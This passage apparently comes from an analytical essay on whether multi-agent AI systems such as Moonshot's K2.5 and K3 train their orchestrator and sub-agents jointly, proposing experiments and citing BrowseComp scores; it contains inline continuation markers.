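The most direct evidence of whether a system is trained jointly would be a statement of which agents' tokens enter the gradient update during team runs. Moonshot's K2.5 uses only the orchestrator's tokens. If Moonshot reported that a later system also used the sub-agents' tokens, that would be a move to joint training, even if the same model still played every role.

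Two experiments would show how much such training matters. First, a developer could run the same swarm with the orchestrator from before and after its training on team runs, keeping the sub-agents and token budget fixed. Second, the developer could replace the sub-agents with another vendor's models that do equally well alone. A large drop in the team's score after this swap would suggest that training had fitted the roles to one another, while a small drop would suggest that the orchestrator had learned something more general.

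Product design offers weaker clues. A company can't have trained the whole team together if customers can choose sub-agents from several vendors. But limiting customers to the company's own model doesn't show that the team was trained together, because the reason may be commercial.

Moonshot has kept its sub-agents frozen through at least two versions, while General Reasoning trains every agent, but two companies are too few to show a trend. Whether agents are trained jointly may also matter less for some tasks in the future. K2.5's swarm scored 78.4 percent on BrowseComp, and a few months later K3 scored 90.4 percent with a million-token context window and without clearing its history. K3 is also a much stronger model in other ways, so the longer window may explain only part of the difference. But if a single context can hold a whole search, developers will have less need to divide the search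 among agents, except to finish it sooner.
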